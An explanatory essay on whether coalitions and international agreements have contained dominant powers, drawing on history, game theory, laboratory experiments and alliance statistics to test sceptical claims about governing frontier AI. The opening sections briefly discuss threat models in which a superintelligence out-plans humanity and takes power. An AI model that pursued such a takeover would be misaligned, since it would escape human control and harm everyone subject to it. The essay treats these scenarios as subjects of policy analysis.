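# Have coalitions and international consensus contained dangerous concentrations of power?

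## The claim that coalitions fail, and how to test it

Power is concentrated when one actor or a small group can impose its will on the rest and none of them can stop it alone, as Napoleon's France could on the European continent in 1810. The usual remedy is for the weaker parties to act together. Greek cities formed a league against Persia in 481 BC, European monarchies fought Napoleon in a series of coalitions, and the founders of the League of Nations and the United Nations hoped that a standing promise of joint action would deter aggressors. These attempts had very different results, and historians and political scientists still disagree about why.

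The question has returned in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI). Companies and governments are competing over frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, and some writers expect the winner, or the AI itself, to become stronger than everyone else combined. Sceptics then argue that coalitions and international agreements have always failed against a much stronger party, so coordinated governance of AI will fail too. Much of that argument rests on historical claims that can be checked.

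### Who makes the claim, and who rejects it

The economist James Miller (2026), in *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, collected historical parallels for thirteen ways superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans, could cause a catastrophe. In several, a small party beat a much larger one. Pizarro, with a few hundred Spaniards, captured the Inca emperor during a civil war and took apart the command structure of a society of millions. The Bolsheviks in Petrograd seized telephone exchanges, bridges and railway stations while rival parties failed to agree on a response. Miller credits Napoleon, Genghis Khan and Julius Caesar with a command of force that "no coalition of contemporaries can easily match". He also gives a reason to expect coordination to fail before any contest starts. He thinks AI laboratories face the same incentives as fishing fleets in an overfished sea,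 where every fleet can see the danger but one that holds back mostly leaves more fish for the others.

Anton Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* gives different reasons for pessimism, focusing on preventive agreements, which states would conclude before powerful AI arrives. He argues that the United States can regulate its own companies without a treaty and wants little from other countries on AI. Neither it nor China wants outsiders to inspect confidential models and training runs, and an enforceable treaty would require some inspection of this kind. Governments also disagree about how much AI matters. Each will probably change its mind several times during years of negotiation, causing early bargains to collapse. Leicht's example is the European Union's AI Act, which began as technical legislation on a marginal issue and almost failed once AI became politically prominent.

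Even so, Leicht's objection is to timing and scope, and he thinks rivals can agree on narrow things in reaction to events. He points out that the naval powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 only when Britain could no longer afford the arms race and the United States had little need for more ships. He also admires the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, though he concedes that it "did not last".

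Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House. They write that international regimes have "rarely emerged from foresight alone". The Chernobyl disaster led to nuclear safety norms, and the 2008 financial crisis led to stronger capital requirements for banks. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, by contrast, Chesterman and Hall (2026) call for an international AI agency now.

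Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the world's chemical weapons inspectorate, read history the opposite way. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), they write that "we have governed global risks before", from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. The UN secretary-general has taken a similar line, urging states in November 2026 to set up AI safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). But Robinson, who wants binding global rules, agrees with the sceptics on one point. In a statement for The Elders, a group of former heads of government and other public figures, she said that AI safety "cannot be left to voluntary agreements" between companies and a few states.

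A longer historical reply comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has proposed an international halt to the advance of AI. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) lists seven cases in which rivals joined forces:

- the Greek league against Persia;
- the Holy League of Spain, Venice and the Pope against the Ottomans in 1571;
- the Crimean War alliance against Russia;
- the Allies of the First World War;
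- the Allies of the Second World War;
- the Chinese Nationalists and Communists against Japan;
- the coalition against the Islamic State after 2014.

The list is good evidence that bitter enemies can cooperate, but weaker evidence that they can contain a much more powerful opponent, because MIRI defines a defensive coalition by the urgency of the threat, not its strength. For example, the list includes the coalition against the Islamic State, which was always weaker than the United States alone.

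### The argument in premises

Neither Miller nor Leicht writes that coalitions always fail. The strong form of the claim is a reconstruction, with three premises:

1. Voluntary coalitions and agreements have failed against a much stronger party.
2. Advanced AI will make power lopsided in the same way, or more so.
3. Nothing relevant differs between AI and the historical cases.

It follows that coordinated governance of AI will fail.

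The historical premise must be that coalitions have always, or almost always, failed. If they failed only some of the time, or only when they formed late, the conclusion depends on which cases AI resembles. The evidence on this premise includes formal models, laboratory experiments, and statistics on five centuries of alliances, including a test of whether great powers combine once one of them holds about a third of their total strength. The rest comes from ancient and non-European state systems, the wars against Napoleon, the League of Nations and the UN, arms agreements, and coalitions against rulers inside a society.

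In the premise about AI, the sceptics have different stronger parties in mind. Miller means the AI itself, which he imagines out-planning humanity as a whole. Leicht means the United States and China, which other governments cannot compel. The Chatham House paper adds private corporations, which increasingly control access to the best models and the computing power behind them. Fighting a hostile machine is quite different from regulating a company or bargaining with Washington as a middle power (a state with real resources that does not lead in frontier AI, such as France, Canada, Japan or India), so a precedent for one may be no use for another.

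Some sceptics of a pause on AI reject the premise that there is a single dominant party to contain. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, an article from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, describes how the US Commerce Department forced the AI company Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026. Anthropic noted that the vulnerability behind the order could already be reproduced in rival systems. If capability spreads that easily, the problem may be policing many parties rather than containing one. The relevant evidence is how AI capability is now distributed and which agreements states and companies have signed.

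The hardest premise to test is whether superhuman AI differs from past cases in any relevant way. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) looked for reference classes (sets of past cases that supply a starting probability for a forecast) and acknowledged that superhuman AI is "in a real sense unprecedented". Miller thinks the differences make matters worse, since a superintelligence would have a far larger advantage in foresight than Cortés had over the Aztecs.

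Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think one difference helps. Suppose two states can each race or hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state ranks the outcomes in this order:

racing alone > both hold back > both race > holding back alone

Each then does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma the two best outcomes change places:

both hold back > racing alone > both race > holding back alone

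Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint to racing ahead alone and races only if it doubts the other's restraint. Their reason is that a race raises the risk of great-power war, of losing control of the AI and of damage to liberal democracy. If they are right, good inspection might replace much of the punishment that would otherwise be needed. But leaders will have this preference only if they believe in those dangers, and Leicht's observation that governments disagree about the importance of AI counts against assuming that they do.

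### Terms

Political scientists have a fairly settled vocabulary for the choices that states make in the shadow of a stronger one.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hegemon | A state strong enough to dominate the other states it deals with | Rome in the Mediterranean after its defeat of Macedon in 168 BC |
| Coalition | Two or more independent actors that agree to act together against, or to limit, a stronger one | The Greek league against Persia |
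| Consensus | A decision that binds only if all parties, or all the major ones, agree, so that each can block it | The vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council |
| Balancing | Allying or arming against the strongest or most threatening actor | France's alliance with Russia against Germany in 1894 |
| Bandwagoning | Joining the stronger or threatening side instead of opposing it | Italy's entry into the war beside Germany in June 1940, as France collapsed |
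| Buck-passing | Leaving the cost of resistance to others while hoping to share the benefit | Prussia's neutrality in 1805, while Austria and Russia fought Napoleon |
| Collective security | A standing promise by all members to act against any one of them that attacks another | Article 16 of the League of Nations Covenant |
| Commitment problem | A deal that both sides would prefer fails because one of them will later be able to break it with profit | Carthage handed its weapons to Rome in 149 BC to secure peace, and Rome then ordered the Carthaginians to abandon their city |
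| Verification | The means by which parties to an agreement check that the others keep it | American and Soviet inspections of each other's missile sites under the treaty of 1987 |

The commitment problem is worst when power is shifting quickly, because a party that expects to be far stronger in two years will struggle to convince others that it will keep a promise it makes today.

### Alliance, consensus and restraint of the weak

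The sceptical claim runs together three arrangements that fail for different reasons.

MIRI's seven cases are all alliances against a strong actor. Such an alliance does not need that actor's consent. Its problems come from its own members, who may join late, leave the fighting to others or make a separate peace.

A consensus that includes the strong actor needs its signature, so the terms must suit it at least as well as having no agreement. The Washington Naval Treaty was a bargain of this kind. Such agreements tend to contain little of substance or lose the strong party, and they seldom end in a defeat that can be dated. In their Chatham House paper, Wilkinson and colleagues warn of the first problem at the UN, where negotiation by consensus risks settling on the lowest common denominator.

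Strong actors can also agree to restrain weaker ones, as they did in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which let five states keep nuclear weapons and barred its other members from acquiring them. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a similar approach for AI, in which an alliance of world powers would intervene to change a rogue state's incentives. Success in restraining weaker states is little evidence of whether anyone can restrain the powers themselves. The United States, the strongest party to the Iran deal, withdrew from it in 2018.

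Sorting the precedents this way weakens some of them. The nuclear weapons precedent that Robinson and Üzümcü cite mixes restraint of the weak with bargains between equals, and infectious disease involves no stronger party. MIRI's plan is also a mixture, because the United States and China would agree to halt their own development and together would stop everyone else. Wartime alliances are a precedent for rivals working together, but none of MIRI's seven cases required the members to give up what they were competing for.

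### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to each case. Did the coalition form in time, before the stronger party had made its gains permanent? Did it hold together under pressure and temptation? Did it contain the stronger party, by defeating it, turning it back or keeping it within limits? And what losses did the effort bring, and what did the coalition put in the stronger party's place?

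The conquest of Mexico shows why the last one matters. In 1519 the Aztec Empire dominated central Mexico, and the Spaniards were one member of a coalition against it. Tlaxcala and other native states supplied most of the soldiers. Miller presents the conquest as the triumph of a small, better-coordinated force, though he mentions that Cortés allied with discontented subject peoples. The coalition formed some ninety years after the Aztecs had begun to expand, too late for many of the peoples they had conquered. It held even after the Aztecs routed the Spaniards in 1520, and it destroyed the empire the following year. Spain then took the empire's place, and the allies became its subjects. The case shows that the weak can combine to bring down a dominant power, but few of the participants can have wanted the result.

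### Why counting cases misleads

Counting the successes and failures among known coalitions would not give a reliable failure rate, because the cases we can see are not a fair sample. This distortion is called a selection effect. The statistician Abraham Wald faced a similar problem in the Second World War, when he had to estimate the weak points of American bombers from the damage on those that returned, while allowing for those that had not.

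A count of wars leaves out the rulers who were deterred from starting one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 rulers consider a bid for dominance. Seventy drop the idea because they expect the others to combine against them. Thirty go ahead, and coalitions stop ten of those. A historian who counts wars will find that coalitions succeeded in 10 cases out of 30, or 33 per cent, even though the prospect or the fact of a coalition stopped 80 rulers out of 100. Nobody knows the real numbers. A list of coalitions that formed is also biased in the other direction, because it omits peoples who thought resistance hopeless and submitted without a fight, and who also leave few traces.

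Neither Miller's list nor MIRI's can yield a success rate, because both chose their cases knowing how they had turned out. Miller looked for takeovers, and agreed in an online reply that the essay "would have been stronger if it included successful defenses". MIRI looked for rivals who united, and none of the coalitions on its list ended in outright defeat. Famous wars are also overrepresented.

The success rate also depends on what counts as one case. Historians usually number seven coalitions against revolutionary and Napoleonic France, and the first five failed. That makes two successes in seven, or one in one if the whole struggle is a single case.

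Whether a coalition counts as a failure also depends on when one stops looking. An observer in 1807 would have called the coalitions against Napoleon a failure, but by 1815 they had defeated him. The Holy League looked successful when it won the battle of Lepanto in October 1571, which is where MIRI's account of it ends, but in 1573 Venice made a separate peace and ceded Cyprus, the island the league had formed to save.

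Historians can reduce these distortions by fixing the end date in advance and by studying the years when a strong state did nothing as well as those when it attacked. They cannot remove the distortions entirely, because successful deterrence leaves so little evidence in the archives. In a laboratory game between one strong player and several weak ones, an experimenter can see when the strong player could have attacked but didn't.

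## Models and laboratory tests of when the weak combine against the strong

When a coalition defeats a would-be conqueror, the states that did not fight keep their independence too. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good, because it is hard to exclude those who did not contribute and one state's enjoyment of it leaves no less for the rest. Every state therefore has a reason to let the others fight, which economists call free riding. This incentive explains much of what political scientists call buck-passing.

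The economist Mancur Olson set out the general argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). People who want the same thing may still fail to get it, because each person has to give something up to contribute, and each contribution makes little difference to the result. Olson expected the problem to be worst in large groups, unless the group could reward those who contributed or punish those who did not.

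Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, applied the idea to states. They concluded that allies will spend too little on common defence and that larger allies will pay more than their proportional share, and they offered figures from NATO and the United Nations in support. If one more division of troops costs 8 and is worth 7 to an alliance's large member and 2 to its small one, the two would gain by raising it together, but neither will raise it alone. If the division is worth 9 to the large member, that member will pay for all of it.

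This result depends on strong assumptions. Boyer (1990), in *A simple and untraditional analysis of western alliance burden‐sharing*, listed four: defence is a pure public good, allies decide what to spend without consulting each other, the alliance produces only one such good, and every ally produces it equally efficiently. Real allies do consult each other. Their armies also guard their own coasts and colonies, so they have reasons to spend on defence that are unrelated to the alliance. Free riding therefore strains coalitions but need not destroy them.

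### Six states and a hegemon

Unlike ordinary defence spending, resistance to a hegemon achieves nothing below a certain size. Suppose that six states, each of strength 3, face a hegemon of strength 10. A coalition wins if its combined strength exceeds the hegemon's, so three states (9) lose and four (12) win. Each state values its independence at 100 and loses 30 by joining, whether or not the coalition wins. All six decide at the same time whether to join.

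An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if no state could do better by changing only its own choice. In pure strategies, where no state leaves its choice to chance, the game has two kinds of stable outcome:

- Nobody joins. A state that joined alone would pay 30 and still lose its independence.
- Exactly four join and two ride free. Each member ends up with 70 and would have nothing if it left. The two outsiders have 100 each and would have only 70 if they joined.

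A coalition of five or six is unstable, because any one member could leave, save its 30 and remain independent. There are also fifteen possible coalitions of four, and each state prefers the five that exclude it, so states that agree that a coalition is needed can still disagree over who should be in it.

A state's choice decides the outcome only if exactly three of the other five join. If the state is unsure what the others will do, it gains on average from joining when the chance of this, multiplied by 100, is greater than 30, which means the chance must exceed 30%.

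That condition is hard to meet. If each of the others joins independently with the same probability *q*, the chance that exactly three join is 10*q*³(1 − *q*)², which exceeds 30% only when *q* is between about 48% and 71%, and never exceeds 35%. If *q* is lower, the coalition will probably be too small even if the state joins, and if *q* is higher, it will probably be large enough without the state. States can therefore weaken a coalition by being too confident that others will join, as well as by being too doubtful. An agreement that names the four members removes the problem, because each then knows that the outcome depends on its joining.

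If the hegemon's strength rises to 16, five states (15) lose and six (18) win, so no state can free-ride. Each state's choice matters only if all five others join, which has probability *q*⁵. For this to exceed 0.3, each state must expect every other to join with a probability above about 0.79, the fifth root of 0.3. Everyone joining is still a stable outcome, but so is nobody joining, and modest doubt about whether each of the others will join is enough to move the group from the first outcome to the second.

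The hegemon can also end this coalition by buying off one member. A state that joins a successful coalition ends up with 70, so a payment slightly above that is enough to make it leave, and the other five then lose everything. At strength 10 the hegemon would have to buy off three states, because a free rider would have good reason to replace the first or second deserter.

| Hegemon's strength | States needed | Possible free riders | States the hegemon must buy off | How likely each other state must seem to join before joining pays |
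|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 11 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 48% to 71% |
| 12 to 14 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 64% to 91% |
| 15 to 17 | 6 | 0 | 1 | Above 79% |
| 18 or more | No coalition can win | – | – | Never |

The sceptics' phrase "a much stronger party" covers several of these rows, but strength alone determines the outcome only in the last one. A hegemon of strength 16 is more than five times as strong as any of its six neighbours, but they can defeat it if they all trust one another. A hegemon of strength 10 can dominate the six if each expects the others to do nothing, even though it is far weaker than they are combined.

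The six states in the example are also equally strong, which real coalition members seldom are. If three of them merged into one state of strength 9, that state would need only one partner to beat a hegemon of strength 10. A coalition would be much easier to organise, but the remaining small states would then have a second powerful neighbour.

### Waiting, balancing and bandwagoning

A state in the example can only join the coalition or stay out, but in reality it can also side with the hegemon. The political scientist Robert Powell modelled this wider choice in *In the Shadow of Power* (1999). In his model, a state that sees one power threaten another can wait while they fight, balance by helping the threatened side, or bandwagon by helping the stronger one.

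Suppose an attacker of strength 10 threatens a state of strength 6, and a third state, also of strength 6, must decide whether to join either side. Suppose also that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength engaged. Alone, the target has a 37.5% chance of winning. The third state can raise that to about 55% by helping the target, or it can raise the attacker's chance from 62.5% to about 73% by joining the attacker.

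Balancing makes the larger difference to the war, but the onlooker also cares about its position afterwards. If it fights beside the target and wins, its neighbour is an equal. If it wins beside the attacker, it may get a share of the spoils, but it will live next to a much stronger partner. Waiting avoids the losses of fighting and may leave both sides exhausted, but it may also leave the onlooker alone against an attacker that has absorbed the target's resources. That attacker would have a strength of 16 and a 73% chance of winning the next war.

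There is therefore no reason to expect weak states to balance as a rule. A state has more reason to wait if it would lose a lot by fighting. It has more reason to bandwagon if the strong side offers a good share of the gains and seems likely to deliver it, and more reason to balance if it expects to be the next target and thinks its help will be decisive. That last condition matters because, as in the six-state example, one state's help may not be enough, and a lone balancer that joins a losing side makes a powerful enemy without gaining anything.

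Promises matter in all of these choices. A bandwagoner has to trust the hegemon to share the spoils, and a balancer has to trust its allies to keep fighting. Shirkey and Savic (2017) treat balancing as a commitment problem and apply their model of balancing and buck-passing to Western Europe in the 1930s.

### Promises when power is shifting

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so there is usually some division that both would prefer to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon argued that states might fight anyway, even if they understood each other's strength and aims perfectly, because neither can be sure the other will keep to a deal. This commitment problem arises especially when one state is growing stronger.

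In Fearon's model, two states divide something worth 1 in every period, such as the income from a disputed territory. Both count the next period's income at δ times the present one's, where δ is between 0 and 1. The rising state would win a war now with probability *p*₁, and from the next period on with the higher probability *p*₂. The winner of a war decides the division for ever, and fighting costs the declining state *c*. In each period the rising state makes a demand, and the declining state accepts it or goes to war. The declining state attacks immediately if

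δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

The left-hand side is roughly the coming shift in power, and the right-hand side depends on the cost of war.

Suppose δ is 0.9, which makes the whole future worth 10. The rising state's chance of victory is about to increase from 40% to 70%, and each side loses 1 by fighting. A war now is worth 5 to the declining state (a 60% chance of 10, minus the loss of 1) and 3 to the rising state. Both would do better under a permanent split of 55% to 45%, which is worth 5.5 to the declining state and 4.5 to the rising one.

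But the split would not last. In the next period a war would be worth only 2 to the declining state, so the rising state could demand 80% of the income and get it. Even if the rising state gave up everything in the first period, the declining state would receive only 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 by keeping the peace, so it does better to attack now.

The shift leads to war because it is fast. If the same thirty points came five at a time over six periods, the rising state could always give up enough of the current period's income to make peace worthwhile for the other side.

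Fearon stressed that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not fear an attack. More openness about intentions would not help, since neither side in the model misunderstands the other. It would help if the rising state could hand over some of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European custom of "compensation", under which a power that gained territory was expected to let others gain some too, as a way of doing this.

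Fearon's main illustration is the outbreak of war in 1914, because German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Even in this case, he thinks it is hard to argue that this fear caused the war by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, and their fear of decline made them more willing to risk that it would not.

Powell later found the same mechanism in several other situations. In Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, side 1 is weak now and will soon be stronger. *M*₁ and *M*₂ stand for what each side can secure by fighting, and *B* for the value of everything they will ever have to divide. The most that side 1 can credibly offer is all of the current period's income, plus whatever will be left later after it has taken the amount it could then win by force. If side 2 can get more than this by fighting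 now, it fights. Rearranged, the condition is

δ*M*₁(*t*+1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *B* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)]

where *t* is the present period. The left-hand side is the growth in side 1's power, and the right-hand side is what the two would save by not fighting. In the example above, *M*₁ is about to rise from 3 to 6 and *M*₂ is 5, so the left-hand side is 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4 and the right-hand side is 10 − 8 = 2. Bargaining breaks down.

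If both sides are very patient and war destroys a fraction *d* of what is at stake, the condition for a preventive war becomes Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the jump in the rising side's chance of victory. If war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, the jump must exceed 25 percentage points. If it would destroy half or more, no jump is large enough. The same thresholds apply to pre-emptive attacks, with Δ now the gap between a side's chance of winning if it strikes first and its chance if it is struck first. Ceding territory can have a similar effect when a small concession, such as a mountain pass, suddenly increases the recipient's military strength.

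Powell also used the 1930s to show why better information may not prevent a war. In 1938, Britain was unsure how much Hitler wanted. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, the British government grew more confident that he wanted more than it would concede, which made it more willing to fight.

The commitment problem gives states a reason to form a coalition early, while they are still strong enough to win, but each would rather that another state fought the preventive war. It also undermines bargains that might replace a war, because a state that accepts the hegemon's bribe will later face a hegemon that has subdued everyone else and no longer needs to pay.

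*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it. The conclusion depends on rivals foreseeing the shift in power. If governments disagree about how much AI matters, as Leicht observed, a declining state may do nothing until it is too late to bargain or attack.

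### A ruler and the groups he can divide

Inside a state, the strong party is often a ruler whose subjects outnumber his armed supporters. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treated limiting such a ruler as a coordination problem for citizens who have no higher authority to appeal to. In his model, the ruler faces two groups, A and B. He can respect the rights of both, violate the rights of both, or violate the rights of one and share the proceeds with the other. He fails only if both groups resist, and a group that resists suffers losses whether or not it succeeds.

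The economists Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui turned the model into a laboratory game. In the version in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (2012), when the ruler wrongs a group, the group loses 6 but he gains only 3, and the rest is lost. If he wrongs only one group, he gives 1 of his 3 to the other.

When the game lasts a single round, this small bribe is enough because the favoured group has no selfish reason to resist, and the victim gives in rather than resist alone. The ruler can also succeed in wronging both groups if each expects the other to submit. Respect for everyone's rights is not a stable outcome, even though it would give the ruler and the two groups the most in total.

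Weingast's remedy requires the game to be repeated. A group that takes the bribe today can then expect no help if the ruler wrongs it later. Suppose each group resists any wrong by the ruler, whether to itself or to the other group, as long as the other has always done the same. This rule is stable, and the ruler does best to wrong neither group, if both groups give enough weight to future payoffs relative to present ones. With Cason and Mui's payoffs, that weight (the discount factor, δ) need only be above a quarter.

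In practice the groups may disagree about what counts as a wrong. One may call a tax robbery while the other thinks it fair, and a clever ruler will keep to actions they disagree about. A constitution or a pact can help by publicly stating the ruler's limits, as the English settlement of 1689 did, so that each group can expect the other to react when the ruler breaks them. Such limits are self-enforcing because the ruler observes them out of self-interest.

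Repetition does not guarantee this result. The repeated game has another stable outcome, in which the ruler wrongs the same group for ever while the other looks on. Cason and Mui saw a further difficulty that Weingast had not considered. The ruler can also remember what each group did, so he can make an example of a favoured group that refuses to cooperate by choosing it as his next victim.

### The resistance game in the laboratory

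In the experiments, one participant played the leader and two, whom Cason and Mui called responders, played the groups. The instructions used neutral words and didn't mention tyrants or rights. "Person 1" chose among squares A to D, and the others chose X or Y.

*Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game* (Cason and Mui, 2007) found that leaders in single-round play left both responders alone only 7% of the time. When the responders could send each other non-binding messages about whether they intended to resist, the figure rose to between 25% and 37%, depending on whether they communicated before or after the leader's choice. Purely selfish players should have ignored such messages, so some people must have been willing to pay to stop an injustice to someone else. When leaders could read the messages, they used them to choose their victims.

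The 2012 study added repetition. Cason and Mui ran 42 sessions with 378 students in the United States and Australia and compared them with 144 participants from the earlier work. Each session lasted about 50 rounds. Participants typically earned US$25 to US$40 at the American university and A$30 to A$60 at the Australian one.

Repetition alone protected responders only weakly. In the later rounds, leaders wronged at least one responder 92.5% of the time when groups changed every round, 79.8% when groups lasted eight rounds, and 67.4% when the same three people stayed together throughout. When a die decided when a group would end, the rate was 87.9%, which was not clearly different from the rate for groups that changed every round. Messages lowered the rate to 75.3% in changing groups and to below 45% in permanent ones.

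Leaders who wronged anyone nearly always used divide and rule, wronging one responder rather than both. Nearly half of the attempts to wrong both came in the first ten rounds, when the responders jointly resisted 69% of such attempts. After that, about 95% of wrongs targeted only one responder.

Leaders also punished disloyal beneficiaries, as Cason and Mui had predicted. In the eight-round games where the leader kept wronging people in most rounds, the beneficiary alone resisted at the start in nine cases. The leader made that person the next victim in eight of them. The experimenters then shuffled the responders' labels each round, so leaders could no longer tell who had defied them. Beneficiaries resisted 30.2% of the time instead of 12.8%, and successful joint resistance rose from 8.4% to 24.8%.

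The message from the beneficiary, the person who stood to gain from staying quiet, mattered most. If the beneficiary did not signal an intention to resist, the two responders resisted together at most 4% of the time, whatever the victim had said. If both signalled it, they resisted together in 48% to 70% of cases. The signals also reduced how often one responder resisted alone.

In these messages, responders could only choose X or Y. *Rich communication, social motivations, and coordinated resistance against divide-and-conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015) let them write what they liked, and successful joint resistance rose from 15% to 58%. The finding that communication restrains leaders has held up reasonably well. Rigdon and Smith found it again when they repeated the single-round experiment in 2010. Cason and Mui also replaced each individual player with a group, which is closer to how parties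 and governments decide, and resistance and divide-and-rule were each as common as with individuals.

The comparisons are more informative than the percentages, which depend on the payoffs Cason and Mui chose. A student who resists alone loses a little money and plays again a minute later, whereas a real ruler can imprison the organiser. The leader in the game never grows stronger from what he takes, and two responders are always enough to stop him, so the experiments don't test what happens when a ruler uses early gains to put himself beyond resistance. They do give good reason to think that private communication helps a coalition form, and that a strong party has much to gain by listening in.

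### Known and unknown thresholds

The responders in that game always knew how many of them had to resist, but states facing a hegemon often do not know this, because they learn its strength only in a war. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this kind of uncertainty in experiments about climate change, in which players had to contribute enough to avert a disaster. They did not tell the players that the experiments were about climate change, and the results bear on any group that must reach a threshold together.

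*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment in which 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany played in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for a common pool, and another €20 they could not spend. A player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each member €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Players first proposed a target and made a non-binding pledge, and then decided in private how much to give.

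When groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, members who shared the burden equally each took home €32.50. If nobody contributed, each received €16. Eight of ten groups avoided the disaster, and in each of the two that failed, a single player gave far less than promised. Another ten groups knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all ten succeeded.

By contrast, when the threshold could be anything from 100 to 200 chips, none of twenty groups avoided the disaster, although four bought enough chips to have some chance, at best 20%. In the ten groups for which only the threshold was uncertain, players proposed an average target of 166 chips, pledged about 158 between them and bought 77. Of these players, 82% gave less than they had pledged, whereas 98% of players with a known threshold gave at least as much as they had pledged.

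The reason is how much each purchase lowers the risk of disaster. When the threshold is 150 and the others have bought 135 chips, a player who buys the last 15 avoids a certain loss of €15. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the buyer and the chip pays back another 5 cents, but each chip after a player's first ten costs €1. The chip is worth €2 to the ten players together, so the group would gain from it, but whoever bought it would lose 80 cents.

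By this reasoning, cooperation should survive a small amount of uncertainty but collapse, with these payoffs, when the range of possible thresholds is 15.8 chips wide (€15 divided by an expensive chip's net cost of 95 cents, after its 5-cent return). Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* with 500 students in five sets of ten groups.

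| Where the threshold could lie | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145 to 155 condition had at least a 30% chance of escape. The break came between a range of ten chips and a range of twenty, as the theory predicted. However, the figures for the known threshold and the widest range match those of 2012, so they probably come from the same sessions, and only the three conditions in between are new evidence. Other experimenters have found that groups do worse still when they do not know the odds, and that they cope better if members signal early that they will contribute a fair share.

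The six states can run into the same problem. Suppose they know only that the hegemon's strength is 7, 10, 13 or 16, each equally likely, so that a winning coalition needs three, four, five or six members. One more member then raises the chance of victory by at most 25 percentage points. That increase is worth at most 25 to the state that joins, which loses 30 by joining, so no state joins whatever it expects the others to do. Yet all six would be better off if all of them joined, and they could have held together against a hegemon known to have strength 16. Uncertainty about a rival's strength can therefore harm a coalition more than knowing that the rival is very strong, even if the uncertain estimate is lower on average.

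To get countries to cooperate when a threshold is uncertain, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the incentives, for example with trade restrictions on countries that stay outside a treaty. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, used such restrictions. If a country would lose more from the restrictions than it would gain by free riding, it is better off joining whenever enough others join, even if nobody knows exactly where the threshold is.

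Unlike a threshold set by nature, a hegemon can bribe coalition members, bluff about its strength or attack before the coalition is ready. The students in Magdeburg also had five practice rounds, which governments facing a new kind of danger don't get. These differences suggest that real coalitions would do worse than the students did.

Larger stakes may instead favor cooperation. Cooperation can survive more uncertainty when the loss threatening each player is larger relative to what the player must give up to prevent it. If independence were worth 200 to each of the six states instead of 100, the 25 points an extra member adds would be worth 50 to that member, and joining would again be worthwhile once enough others joined. A government that expects conquest may value its survival at many times what it would lose by resisting. Experiments with students playing for €15 cannot show whether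 it does, or whether it will believe in the danger early enough to act on that comparison.

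## Five centuries of great-power alliances in numbers

Europe's rulers feared conquest, and their treaties show how they responded. In March 1495 Venice, Milan, the Pope, Spain and the Holy Roman Emperor formed a league against Charles VIII of France, who had just marched through Italy and taken Naples. For the next five centuries Europe's great powers, the few states in each period strong enough to fight any of the others, made and broke alliances almost continuously.

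Most writing on the balance of power relies on the famous would-be conquerors: Philip II of Spain, Louis XIV, Napoleon, and Germany in the two world wars. They are famous largely because coalitions fought them, so these cases cannot show how often a strong state met no coalition. In *Hegemonic Threats and Great Power Balancing in Europe, 1494/5-2000* (2002), the American political scientists Levy and Thompson complained that hardly anyone had systematically tested the basic proposition that coalitions form against strong states. They published their own test in 2005, covering the years 1495 to 1999.

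### Armies in Europe

Levy and Thompson compared periods in which one state was far ahead with periods in which none was, whether or not the leader attacked anyone. They measured military strength by army size, because in Europe the main danger to a state's independence came overland. They then counted how many other great powers, if any, allied against the leader.

If five great powers have armies of 200,000, 150,000, 100,000, 100,000 and 50,000 men, the leader has a third of the total. If it adds 100,000 men and the others add none, its share rises to 43%. Counting soldiers is crude because it ignores training, weapons and money, but historians can estimate army sizes for both 1550 and 1950.

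The great powers tended strongly to ally against the leader once it held about a third or more of total military capability, and the coalitions grew as its share rose. They showed no such tendency when its share was below a third. Levy and Thompson summarised the result in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007) as systematic balancing against land powers that approached hegemony in Europe, but not against weaker leaders.

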